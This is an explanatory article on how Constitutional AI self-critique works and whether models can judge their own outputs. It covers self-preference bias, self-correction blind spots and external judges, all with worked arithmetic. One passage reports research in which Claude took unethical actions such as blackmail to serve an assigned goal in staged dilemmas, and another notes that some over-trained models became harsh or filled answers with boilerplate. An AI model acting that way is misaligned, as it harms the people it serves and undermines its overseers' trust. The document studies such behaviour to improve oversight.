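# Should a Model Judge Its Own Outputs in Constitutional Self-Critique? Self-Preference Bias and the Use of a Stronger External Judge

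## How does constitutional self-critique work, and which model does the judging?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to follow written rules while using few human labels. The developer writes a short list of principles in plain English, called the constitution. A language model uses these principles to critique and rewrite answers, and to pick the better of two answers. The developer then trains a model on the output. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

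The best-known part is self-critique, in which a model criticises its own answer. The model that writes the answer is the generator. A critic describes what is wrong with the answer, and a judge gives a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. In self-judging, the generator also acts as the critic or judge.

Self-judging is cheap and needs no second model. However, if a model gives a bad answer because of a gap in its training, it still has that gap when it judges the answer. It may also rate its own work too generously. The main alternative is an external judge, meaning any model other than the generator. Developers often choose a stronger judge, meaning one more capable than the generator, but an external judge can also be of equal or lower ability.

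Anthropic wanted a model in this role to address limits of the standard technique at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands of them, and the developer uses their choices to train a preference model, a network that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Bai and colleagues had found that assistants trained this way on harmful requests became evasive, because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. They also objected that nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of labels, whereas anyone can read a page of principles. Finally, they wanted a form of supervision that might still work once models match or exceed people at some tasks. They said this would require the supervisor to keep pace with the capability of the model it supervises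 and to stay aligned with the intended goals. A model that supervises itself meets the capability condition automatically, but it is never more capable than the model it supervises.

### Draft, critique, revision

The procedure starts with a model that Anthropic had trained using human feedback on helpfulness alone. Such a model tends to comply with harmful requests. The main runs use a version with 52 billion parameters. The researchers give the model a red-team prompt, which is designed to draw out a harmful answer. In their example, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (a made-up name).

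Next the researchers append an instruction to the same conversation, asking the model to identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, among other faults. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. The researchers then ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and it produces a new answer that advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. They keep only the user's question and the revised answer. Since this has the same format as the original exchange, they can run the loop again on the revision. They ran it four times for each prompt.

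The constitution for this stage consists of 16 principles, each pairing a critique instruction with a revision instruction, and the procedure draws one at random each round. Many of the principles overlap. Some address harm in general, while others target sexism, criminal advice or suitability for children. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. They also had to show the model worked examples because it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

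The critic in this loop has less power than the word "judge" suggests. It awards no score, and no model decides whether a revision is good enough to keep: as the paper describes the training set, revisions from all four rounds go in. So a weak critique does its damage indirectly, by leaving a fault for the revision to carry forward. In an appendix example about shoplifting, the second critique calls the revised answer perfect, and the second revision comes out almost word for word the same. The instructions do lean the other way. Several presuppose that there is a fault to find, and a few request the strongest argument that the response was harmful, which ought to make an easy pass less likely. (It may also produce bad criticism, and Bai and colleagues did find many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated.)

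There were 182,831 red-team prompts, of which crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a pretrained model generated 140,335. Four critique-revision pairs per prompt produced roughly 731,000 revisions. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text, on those revisions. They mixed in helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts to keep the model useful. They call the result SL-CAI, where SL stands for supervised learning. It learns to give immediately the kind of answer that the helpful model reached only after criticism.

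### Comparisons and reinforcement learning

In the second stage, SL-CAI generates two answers to each red-team prompt. A "feedback model" then receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B), and picks the better one. Under a typical principle, the better answer is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The principle for each comparison is drawn at random from a list of 16, which is separate from the list of 16 critique principles.

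The feedback model does not need to write anything. The researchers read off the probability it assigns to "(A)" and to "(B)" as the next piece of text and normalise the two:

target for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, the training target for (A) is 0.75. This soft label preserves the feedback model's uncertainty, and it worked much better than labeling one response the winner and the other the loser. In a variant, the feedback model reasons step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually commits to one option, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them between 0.4 and 0.6 to stop the trained models from giving extreme responses.

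These 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons cover only harmlessness. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained one preference model on the mixture and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, starting from SL-CAI and adding nearly a million model-written prompts. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. As with any reward, training on it for too long can produce bad behavior, and some over-trained models became harsh or filled their answers with reassuring boilerplate.

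### Who judged in 2022

Descriptions of the method often simplify it. For example, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes Constitutional AI as models that critique and revise their own outputs based on predefined principles. This is accurate for the first stage but omits the second, in which a different model produces the labels that shape the reward.

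In the first stage, the same 52-billion-parameter helpful model writes the draft, the critique and the revision in a single conversation, where the draft appears as the assistant's own previous turn.

In the second stage, the judge is usually a pretrained model that has had no assistant training. Bai and colleagues call it "independent", and it counts as an external judge because it is a separate model from SL-CAI. Its independence is limited, however, because it and SL-CAI's base model both come from Anthropic's own series of pretrained models, which learned to predict text in much the same way. The researchers also did not choose the judge for being stronger. They tested candidate judges on 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic staff had ranked, and concluded from the trend that models larger than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with a preference model trained on human labels.

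The step-by-step variant is closer to self-judging. It uses the helpful model to compare responses, because that model writes better reasoning than a pretrained one. The responses come from SL-CAI, which was trained on the helpful model's revisions, so the judge is comparing text that resembles its own.

The researchers relied mainly on people to judge whether the method worked. At each turn of a conversation, crowdworkers chose between replies from two different models. The researchers used more than 18,000 of these choices to compute Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses, as in chess. They tracked harmlessness across successive revisions with preference models trained only on human comparisons, but cautioned that these models' scores become less reliable at high values. They also used a model fine-tuned on crowdworkers' ratings to score harmfulness from 0 to 4.

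The 2022 Constitutional AI method is only partly self-judging. A model criticises its own drafts, but a related model supplies the harmlessness labels, and humans or a model trained on human judgements evaluate the result. Evidence that the method produced a less harmful assistant therefore doesn't show that a model can be trusted to grade itself, because the published results did not rely on self-assigned grades.

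### Three formats for a verdict

The feedback model compared two answers and picked one. In this format one answer always wins, even if both answers to the wifi question explain how to break in.

For the 0-to-4 harmfulness rating, the judge scores one conversation without comparing it with another. Anthropic's more recent tests also use this format. *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary of one such evaluation, describes how an investigator model builds scenarios where the constitution would lead to different behaviour from that of a generically well-behaved model. Each transcript then gets a score from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 on 15 dimensions.

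A rubric breaks the verdict into separate yes-or-no criteria. For the wifi question, these might include whether the reply names a tool for breaking in, whether it says that unauthorised access may be illegal, and whether it offers a lawful way to get online. The score is the number of criteria met. Bai and colleagues used no rubric, but the format matters for self-judging because it gives the judge less room to decide on overall impression.

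### Leniency, self-preference and shared blind spots

A judge that lets a bad answer through may be doing so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A lenient judge tends to pass answers that break the rule, whoever wrote them, so it accepts the VeryEasyHack reply from any model. A stricter instruction might help, but switching to another lenient judge would not.

Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own outputs above equally good outputs by others. A judge with this bias objects to the VeryEasyHack reply when another model wrote it but is more lenient toward its own version. Self-preference is harmful when the judge favours its own answer even though that answer is worse. In that case, a different judge could help even if it is no more capable, provided it is not also biased toward the generator's text.

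A shared blind spot is an error that the judge misses because it would make the same error. Suppose the revised wifi answer gives no help with hacking but falsely adds that using any network without a password is legal everywhere. If the judge has learned the same falsehood, it will approve the sentence no matter who wrote it or how strict the judge's instructions are. Catching the error requires a judge with correct information on this point. A stronger judge may have it, and so may a weaker one with different training, but an external judge from the same model family (one developer's line of related models) may not.

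Self-preference, leniency and blind spots can be hard to tell apart in practice, because each can result in a bad answer getting a good mark. Changing the answer's author while keeping the judge and the fault the same isolates self-preference. Telling leniency from a blind spot also requires checking whether the judge can recognise the fault at all. Bai and colleagues did not measure any of the three separately, so what follows is inferred from how the procedure works.

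| Step in the 2022 method | Judge or critic | Leniency | Self-preference | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | The helpful model, on its own draft | Yes, as a mild or empty critique | Yes, as gentler treatment of its own draft | Yes, at full strength |
| Comparison labels | A related pretrained model, or the helpful model in the step-by-step variant | Little, since one answer must win | Largely cancels | Yes |
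| Reward in training | A preference model trained on those labels and on human helpfulness labels | Whatever the labels carry over | Whatever the labels carry over | Whatever the labels carry over |
| Outcome tests | Crowdworkers, and models trained on their labels | Human leniency only | None from the crowdworkers | Mainly errors that people also miss |

The entry "largely cancels" needs an argument, because it goes against the common picture of a model voting for itself. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the quality it can see, q, plus a fixed bonus b if the answer is its own. When the judge compares its own answer A with another model's answer B, the difference is

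q(A) + b − q(B)

and the bonus decides every case in which A is worse by less than b. In the comparison step of Constitutional AI, however, the same policy (the model under training) wrote both answers. Whatever bonus the judge attaches to that author, it attaches twice:

(q(A) + b) − (q(B) + b) = q(A) − q(B)

The bonus drops out. This would hold even if SL-CAI judged its own pairs, which it did not.

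Pairing two answers from the same model does not remove bias that depends on the text rather than the author. The answers differ in wording, and a judge may give a higher score to the one it finds more probable. The bonus then differs between the answers and no longer cancels, so training would drift towards the judge's preferred phrasing. Pairing also does not remove shared blind spots. Suppose answer A contains an error that should lower its score by e points, but the judge cannot detect it. The label will be wrong whenever A looks better than B by less than e, and a preference model trained on such labels will reward the error.

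This reasoning relies on a simple model of scoring, not on experimental findings, and a real judge's bonus for its own outputs may not be constant. It suggests that self-preference in the narrow sense should matter most when answers by different authors compete, or when a model's own output has to meet a fixed standard. The crowdworker test compared answers by different authors, but its judges were not among those authors. Replacing the crowdworkers with one of the competing models would allow self-preference to affect the results.

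### How Anthropic describes its practice in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, with a short account of how it uses the document at various stages of training. Anthropic says this approach has evolved significantly since it first trained Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. Claude itself uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data, including responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses, which Anthropic can use to train future versions. Claude therefore appears as both generator and judge, but the model that learns from the data is a later version, and Anthropic does not specify in this account which version ranks whose answers.

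The earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, whereas Anthropic's later *Claude's Constitution* is a long explanatory text that generally favours cultivating judgement over strict rules, apart from a few hard constraints. The company grants that rules make violations easier to identify and that relying on judgement sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". This loss affects the judge as well as the generator. A judge can check fairly mechanically whether a reply names a hacking tool, but the verdict on whether it shows practical wisdom depends heavily on who is judging. Anthropic nonetheless wrote in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

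Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) use a form of critique and revision in *Teaching Claude Why*, which aimed to stop Claude from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, to serve its assigned goal in staged dilemmas. One of their training sets, generated with Claude Sonnet 4, consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude drafts and improves the user's message, and an initial response follows. Claude then reviews the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit. When the researchers left out this last rewrite, the trained model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19 percent. They credit the rewrite with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1 percent when it is included. They compared rewriting only with no rewriting, so the result doesn't show whether a different or stronger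 model would have done the job better.

An earlier attempt in the same project was less successful. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas and used a language-model judge to keep those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in its own training did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this preference model, much like Claude, was poorly calibrated on what appropriate behaviour looks like in such situations. If they are right, the preference model was unreliable in the same situations where Claude needed correcting, even though it was a separate network.

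## Can a model find the faults in its own answers?

Self-judging could work because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Checking a reply against a constitution could likewise be easier than writing one that follows it. A model trained only to be helpful writes the wifi-hacking advice because its training made that reply likely. If asked whether the reply is illegal, the same model may well answer yes. In that case it can recognise a violation it didn't avoid, and it could fix the answer in a second pass without another model's help.

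Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into something measurable, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers on a task, where the scores come from a trusted source such as an answer key. A verifier g rates the same answers without seeing the key. The researchers then give more weight to the answers that g rates highly, usually by discarding everything below a threshold. The gap is the resulting improvement:

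gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

In self-judging, f and g are the same model.

Some arithmetic shows what this rewards. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the model is right a fraction p of the time. As a judge, it passes a fraction a of its right answers and a fraction b of its wrong ones. Then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model answers correctly half the time, and passes 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, about 67 percent of the answers that pass are correct, a gain of about 17 points. A lenient judge that passes everything produces no gain, and neither does a harsh judge that rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. Stricter instructions therefore help only if they reduce the pass rate for wrong answers by a larger proportion than the pass rate for right ones.

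Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. A model that is 99 percent accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle.

### How the gap varies with task and size

The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A model then verified each answer once. They used base models, which have had no assistant training. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the pattern across tasks is more informative than the exact figures.

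On school and competition mathematics, nearly all forms of self-verification failed to help the smallest models, even though these models got a fair number of answers right. Medium and large models gained when they reasoned in writing before giving a score. Asking only for a "Correct" or "Incorrect" label was less reliable and sometimes produced no gain even in models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. The relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute when models reasoned in writing and gave a score from 1 to 10.

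The gains were modest, though. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, filtering answers with any one of three verification formats raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.65. Every model the researchers plotted gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. Song and colleagues call this self-bias, but the models scored only their own answers, so leniency toward all answers would produce the same pattern.

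Trivia questions gave a very different result. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent of them correctly, and filtering its answers changed accuracy by less than a third of a point. The smaller models gained less than one point or lost slightly. This makes sense, because rereading a guess can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as who won a certain election.

Sudoku should be ideal for self-verification because a grid is easier to check than to solve, and self-verification did help the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved under 9 percent of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its answers with its own checks raised this by 17 percentage points. But the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that even checking a grid takes some reasoning and planning, and that models' training data contains far more checking of mathematics than of Sudoku. If they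 are right, a model may be unable to check its own answers even on tasks where checking is easier in principle than solving.

### Sharpening: what a model can gain from itself

It is unclear why self-judging should ever work, because the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't gain information by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that the model already has the information but in a form that is hard to reach. A model can easily compute the probability of an answer it has already written, but finding its most probable answer to a prompt can be infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length.

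They use the word sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, meaning a score derived from the model alone. In the simplest version the self-reward is the log of the probability that the model gives the answer. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, has the ideal solution

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

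Sharpening shifts probability toward the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the rule squares and rescales these to roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Accuracy rises from 50 to 66 percent if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30 to 24 percent if the second is correct.

Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per question and kept the most probable. On every dataset, at least one model did better this way than with the standard method of always taking the most likely next word-piece. Training a small Microsoft model, Phi3.5-Mini, on its own most probable answers to competition mathematics improved its accuracy by about 19 percent relative to the standard method. But choosing the most probable answer sometimes made results worse. When the model was poor at the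 task, its probabilities were a bad guide. In another case, the rule favoured short answers because shorter text is more probable, and these answers left out the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

Huang and colleagues note that a model prompted to act as a judge also fits their framework, with its verdict as the self-reward, but they didn't test one. Their account needs to be amended before it applies to constitutional self-critique, because the constitution comes from outside the model. A model can learn from a principle that a certain kind of answer is unwelcome, which it may have had no way of guessing. But self-critique can't supply the ability to apply the principle correctly, or any facts needed to do so.

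### Better revisions from poor critiques

In the 2022 Constitutional AI experiments, a model seemed able to find faults in its own answers. Bai and colleagues inspected samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but less obviously. With each revision, preference-model scores rose for harmlessness and fell for helpfulness.

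The revisions were good even though many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. To test whether the critiques helped, Bai and colleagues skipped them and told the model to rewrite its answer directly. Small models did worse without the critique. For large models the difference was barely noticeable, although critiqued revisions always scored slightly higher. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help uncover subtler harms.

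So the improvement in large models came mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content, which works even if the model hasn't correctly identified the fault. A model can follow that instruction by replacing the whole answer with a polite refusal and some advice, which is close to what happened in the wifi example. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can clean up its own answers when told to, but rather weak evidence that it can find what is wrong with them.

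OpenAI tested this more directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) by training models on human-written critiques, mostly of short summaries. In one example, the model summarises a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game, Minecraft. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

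Their results on revision broadly agree with those of Bai and colleagues. Revisions based on a critique beat direct revisions only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Even then, using the extra computation to write several direct revisions and keep the best one appeared to work better. Small models barely improved their answers with either method.

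### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques contain everything it can detect. They had each model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer was flawed, and the researchers chose the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model critiqued each answer. People judged whether each critique was valid and rated its severity, except in synthetic tasks, where a program judged only validity. The researchers then chose the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

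If the first method picks better answers, the model is responding to flaws that its critiques leave out. The first method did better on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the critiques fell short by about the same amount in larger models as in smaller ones.

The comparison favoured the critiques because an outside check threw out the invalid ones, which makes the shortfall on summaries more striking. Still, the shortfall may not mean that the model knows of specific errors it fails to mention. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be weak, and mark the summary down without noticing any particular fault.

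An empty critique from a constitutional critic is therefore poor evidence that an answer has no violations. It may be worth also asking the critic for the probability of a violation, and rechecking the answer when that probability is high but the critique is bland.

### A recent test with laws as the constitution

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) applied critique and revision to more recent models, using articles of the French penal code as the constitution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorted each prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model under test answered the prompt, received the relevant articles, critiqued its answer by checking whether it could lead to a violation of any of them, and revised it once. For comparison, the researchers ran the 2022 critique-revision loop four times with its original principles. Neither version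 involved training.

The study used 1,000 adversarial prompts, written to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answers were harmful. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from GPT-5's judgments and the second from Gemini's.

| Model revising its own answers | Harmful at first | After the 2022 loop | After the loop with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
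| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% / 66.3% | 14.5% / 19.2% | 3.6% / 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% / 94.1% | 29.5% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% / 66.0% | 14.9% / 19.2% | 5.0% / 6.8% |

These large drops are the best evidence here that a model can repair answers it should not have given. GPT-5 was an external judge for all three models. Gemini judged its own answers in the first row, but it was stricter than GPT-5 in every cell of the table, including the cells in that row. The drops therefore don't depend on a model judging itself leniently.

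The cause of these improvements is less clear, because Delage and colleagues did not test revision without a critique or with a critique written by another model. Their revision instruction is also forceful by itself, since it bans anything that could encourage harmful acts, even in a fictional or creative context. Given Bai and colleagues' result, much of the improvement would probably remain without the critique. The advantage of the legal articles may also be confounded, because the legal version always supplied rules chosen to fit the prompt, while the 2022 loop drew its principles at random. For Mistral and Qwen, another model did the sorting, which in effect gave them an outside hint about what kind of fault to look for.

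There is also no human verdict on the revised answers. The researchers regularly reviewed the judges' reasoning, but the percentages are the judges' own.

### Correcting reasoning without help

Models do much worse when the fault is a mistake in reasoning or fact. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, starts from the finding that self-correction fails without oracle labels, meaning feedback from a source that has the right answers. It reports that asking a model to reconsider its answer to a simple factual question could make it waver between answers. A different Huang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that self-feedback on reasoning suffers without such labels. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites later studies that attribute the problem to models' difficulty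 detecting and locating errors.

A review can do harm because it also puts correct answers at risk. If a model is right a fraction p of the time, and a review fixes a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − ps

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a review that fixes a fifth of its errors raises its accuracy by 2 percentage points. If the review also spoils 5 percent of the correct answers, it lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, for a net loss of 2.5. To break even, the review can spoil no more than about 2 percent of the correct answers.

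Tsui's own question is whether models miss their errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them. To find out, he put the same error in two places. In one condition the user's message contains it, for instance the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply contains it, and the model simply carries on writing from there. The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that the model loses in the second condition:

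blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's text but 28 percent of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65 percent, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. It was 52.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since each model could fix the error when it came from a user.

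The model in Tsui's experiment has what it needs to correct the error but doesn't use it, so this differs from a shared blind spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached the right answer 12 percent of the time after an error of its own, and 87 percent of the time with "Wait" added. Tsui attributes the problem largely to training data. Typical instruction-tuning examples show polished answers, and more than half of them contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that would mark a correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models, whose training data contains many such corrections, had small or negative blind spots.

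The leading models in 2026 reason before they answer, so this last result suggests that failure to reconsider is a smaller problem for them than the headline figure implies. However, the test covers none of the newest models.

There are two more reasons not to read 64.5 percent as the rate at which constitutional self-critique fails. First, Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything. A critique request is a much stronger prompt than "Wait", so it might remove most of the effect, though Tsui didn't test that. Second, the errors were planted, and many were ones the model would not normally make. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

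That second figure is the more worrying one for self-judging. Tsui treats it as a lower bound on how many errors a model could have caught in its own work, and says that the rest are ambiguous. Some may be errors the model could catch under a better prompt. But many are probably cases where it lacks the relevant knowledge, and then relabelling the text as someone else's does no good. (Whether a model also gives milder verdicts on text presented as its own is a separate question, which belongs with the causes of self-preference.)

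### Why an obvious harm is easier than a subtle mistake

The good results on harmful answers and the bad ones on reasoning fit together once the two tasks are taken apart.

Most first drafts written in response to adversarial prompts are bad. At least 57 percent were harmful in the Statutory AI experiment, so a critic that objected to everything would usually be right. On ordinary questions, most drafts from a good model are fine, and the same critic would do more damage than good. Tests on red-team prompts hardly measure this damage, because needlessly rewriting a harmless answer seldom makes it harmful. The rewrite may make the answer less useful, though, as the falling helpfulness scores in 2022 suggest.

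Harmful answers and faulty proofs also need different repairs. A model can remove a hacking tip by deleting it or refusing altogether, without knowing whether the app exists. Correcting a faulty proof requires finding the bad step and producing a good one, so a refusal would not count.

Finally, a model can recognise an obvious harm from the text alone, as in "use this app to log in to your neighbour's wifi". Checking whether a statistic is right or a medical dose is safe requires facts outside the text, and a model that rereads its answer relies on the same memory that produced it. One would therefore expect the near-zero gap on trivia.

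A constitution's principle against helping with crimes mostly concerns faults visible in the text, so self-critique has a fair chance of enforcing it. Applying a principle of honesty or accuracy often depends on facts outside the text, and repeating the critique doesn't correct an error that the model misses both when it writes the answer and when it critiques it.

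## How much do models favour their own answers once quality is taken into account?

The simplest way to look for self-preference is to have a model compare its own answers with another model's and count how often it picks its own, which gives a raw win rate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of model judges, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that models and people awarded, and took a judge's higher scores for its own answers as evidence of bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues object in *Play Favorites* (2025) that this leaves open how the two sets of scores relate. A model may give higher scores than a person would to all answers, including its own.

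A more basic problem with raw win rates is that a better model should prefer its own answers. If a strong model prefers its own answers to a very weak model's 95 percent of the time, it may be right every time.

Telling merit from bias requires a reference label, a verdict from another source on which answer is better, because the opposing model may be biased too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B judge the same pairs of their answers. Qwen picked its own 52.3 percent of the time, and Llama picked Qwen's 50.0 percent of the time. Measured against Llama's verdicts, Qwen appears slightly biased towards its own answers. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama was the biased judge.

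### Tasks with an answer key

The cleanest reference labels come from tasks where a program can check the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions (from MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). They tested eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Judges are often sensitive to which answer comes first, so each judged every pair in both orders, and two contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

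The researchers then looked at the pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, it was right 97 percent of the time in mathematics, 84 percent on the exam questions and 85 percent in programming. Across the eleven judges, accuracy at the task correlated strongly with accuracy at judging it (coefficients of 0.71 to 0.90). So most of strong models' self-preference on these tasks is legitimate.

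However, when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 74 percent of the time on the exam questions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen did so 58 and 54 percent of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to favour their own answer when it is wrong.

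These two tendencies have opposite effects on the number of bad verdicts. If a weak model loses 30 of every 100 comparisons and picks itself in half of those, it gives 15 bad verdicts. A strong model that loses 5 and picks itself in 86 percent of them gives about 4. The strong model is therefore the better judge overall, even though it is more likely to pick its own answer when that answer is worse.

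The trend is also less regular than it appears from the Qwen figures. In mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers 34 percent of the time, about as often as the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The 86 percent for Qwen2.5-72B is an average that weights every opponent equally. It includes five scores of 100 percent, four of them against small models that seldom solve a problem Qwen gets wrong, so some of these scores must be based on very few cases.

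These figures also can't separate self-preference from a mistake the model makes both when answering and when judging, because a judge that repeats its mistake would pick the same wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### Open-ended answers

Most constitutional judgements have no answer key. To measure self-preference without one, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, which they call the gold judgment. They sampled 500 items each from AlpacaEval (everyday instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and a German-to-English translation set. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the majority vote picks that judge's answer.

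They model the judge's choice as

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the judge's bonus for its own answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A fair judge would pick the answer with probability σ(δ), so the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The same bonus can produce very different DBG scores. With b = 0.4 and two equally good answers (δ = 0), the probability rises from 50 to 60 percent, a score of 10 points. If the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3), it rises from 95.3 to 96.8 percent, a score of 1.5 points. Scores are therefore hard to compare between judges whose answers differ a lot in quality.

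By this measure, larger models looked less biased. Among models without assistant training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6 points and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the instructions and at judging quality.

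As a check on the panel, people compared two Llama models' answers to 100 instructions. People preferred the larger model's answer 63 percent of the time and the panel preferred it 66 percent of the time, but the two agreed on only 74 percent of individual items. The panel is therefore more reliable for estimating overall win rates than for identifying which answers a judge was wrong to favour.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied judges that score one answer at a time, which is closer to checking an answer against a constitution. They separate self-preference from leniency with a regression, which in simplified form is

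judge's score = strictness + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a sibling model)

The strictness term measures how generous the judge is in general, and β measures how closely it follows human opinion. γ is its preference for its own answers, and λ is its preference for those from the rest of its model family. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

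Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged the answers. Three trained annotators also scored every answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such effect, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than the human scores warranted, mainly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family.

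The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. That is still about the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of them ranks higher.

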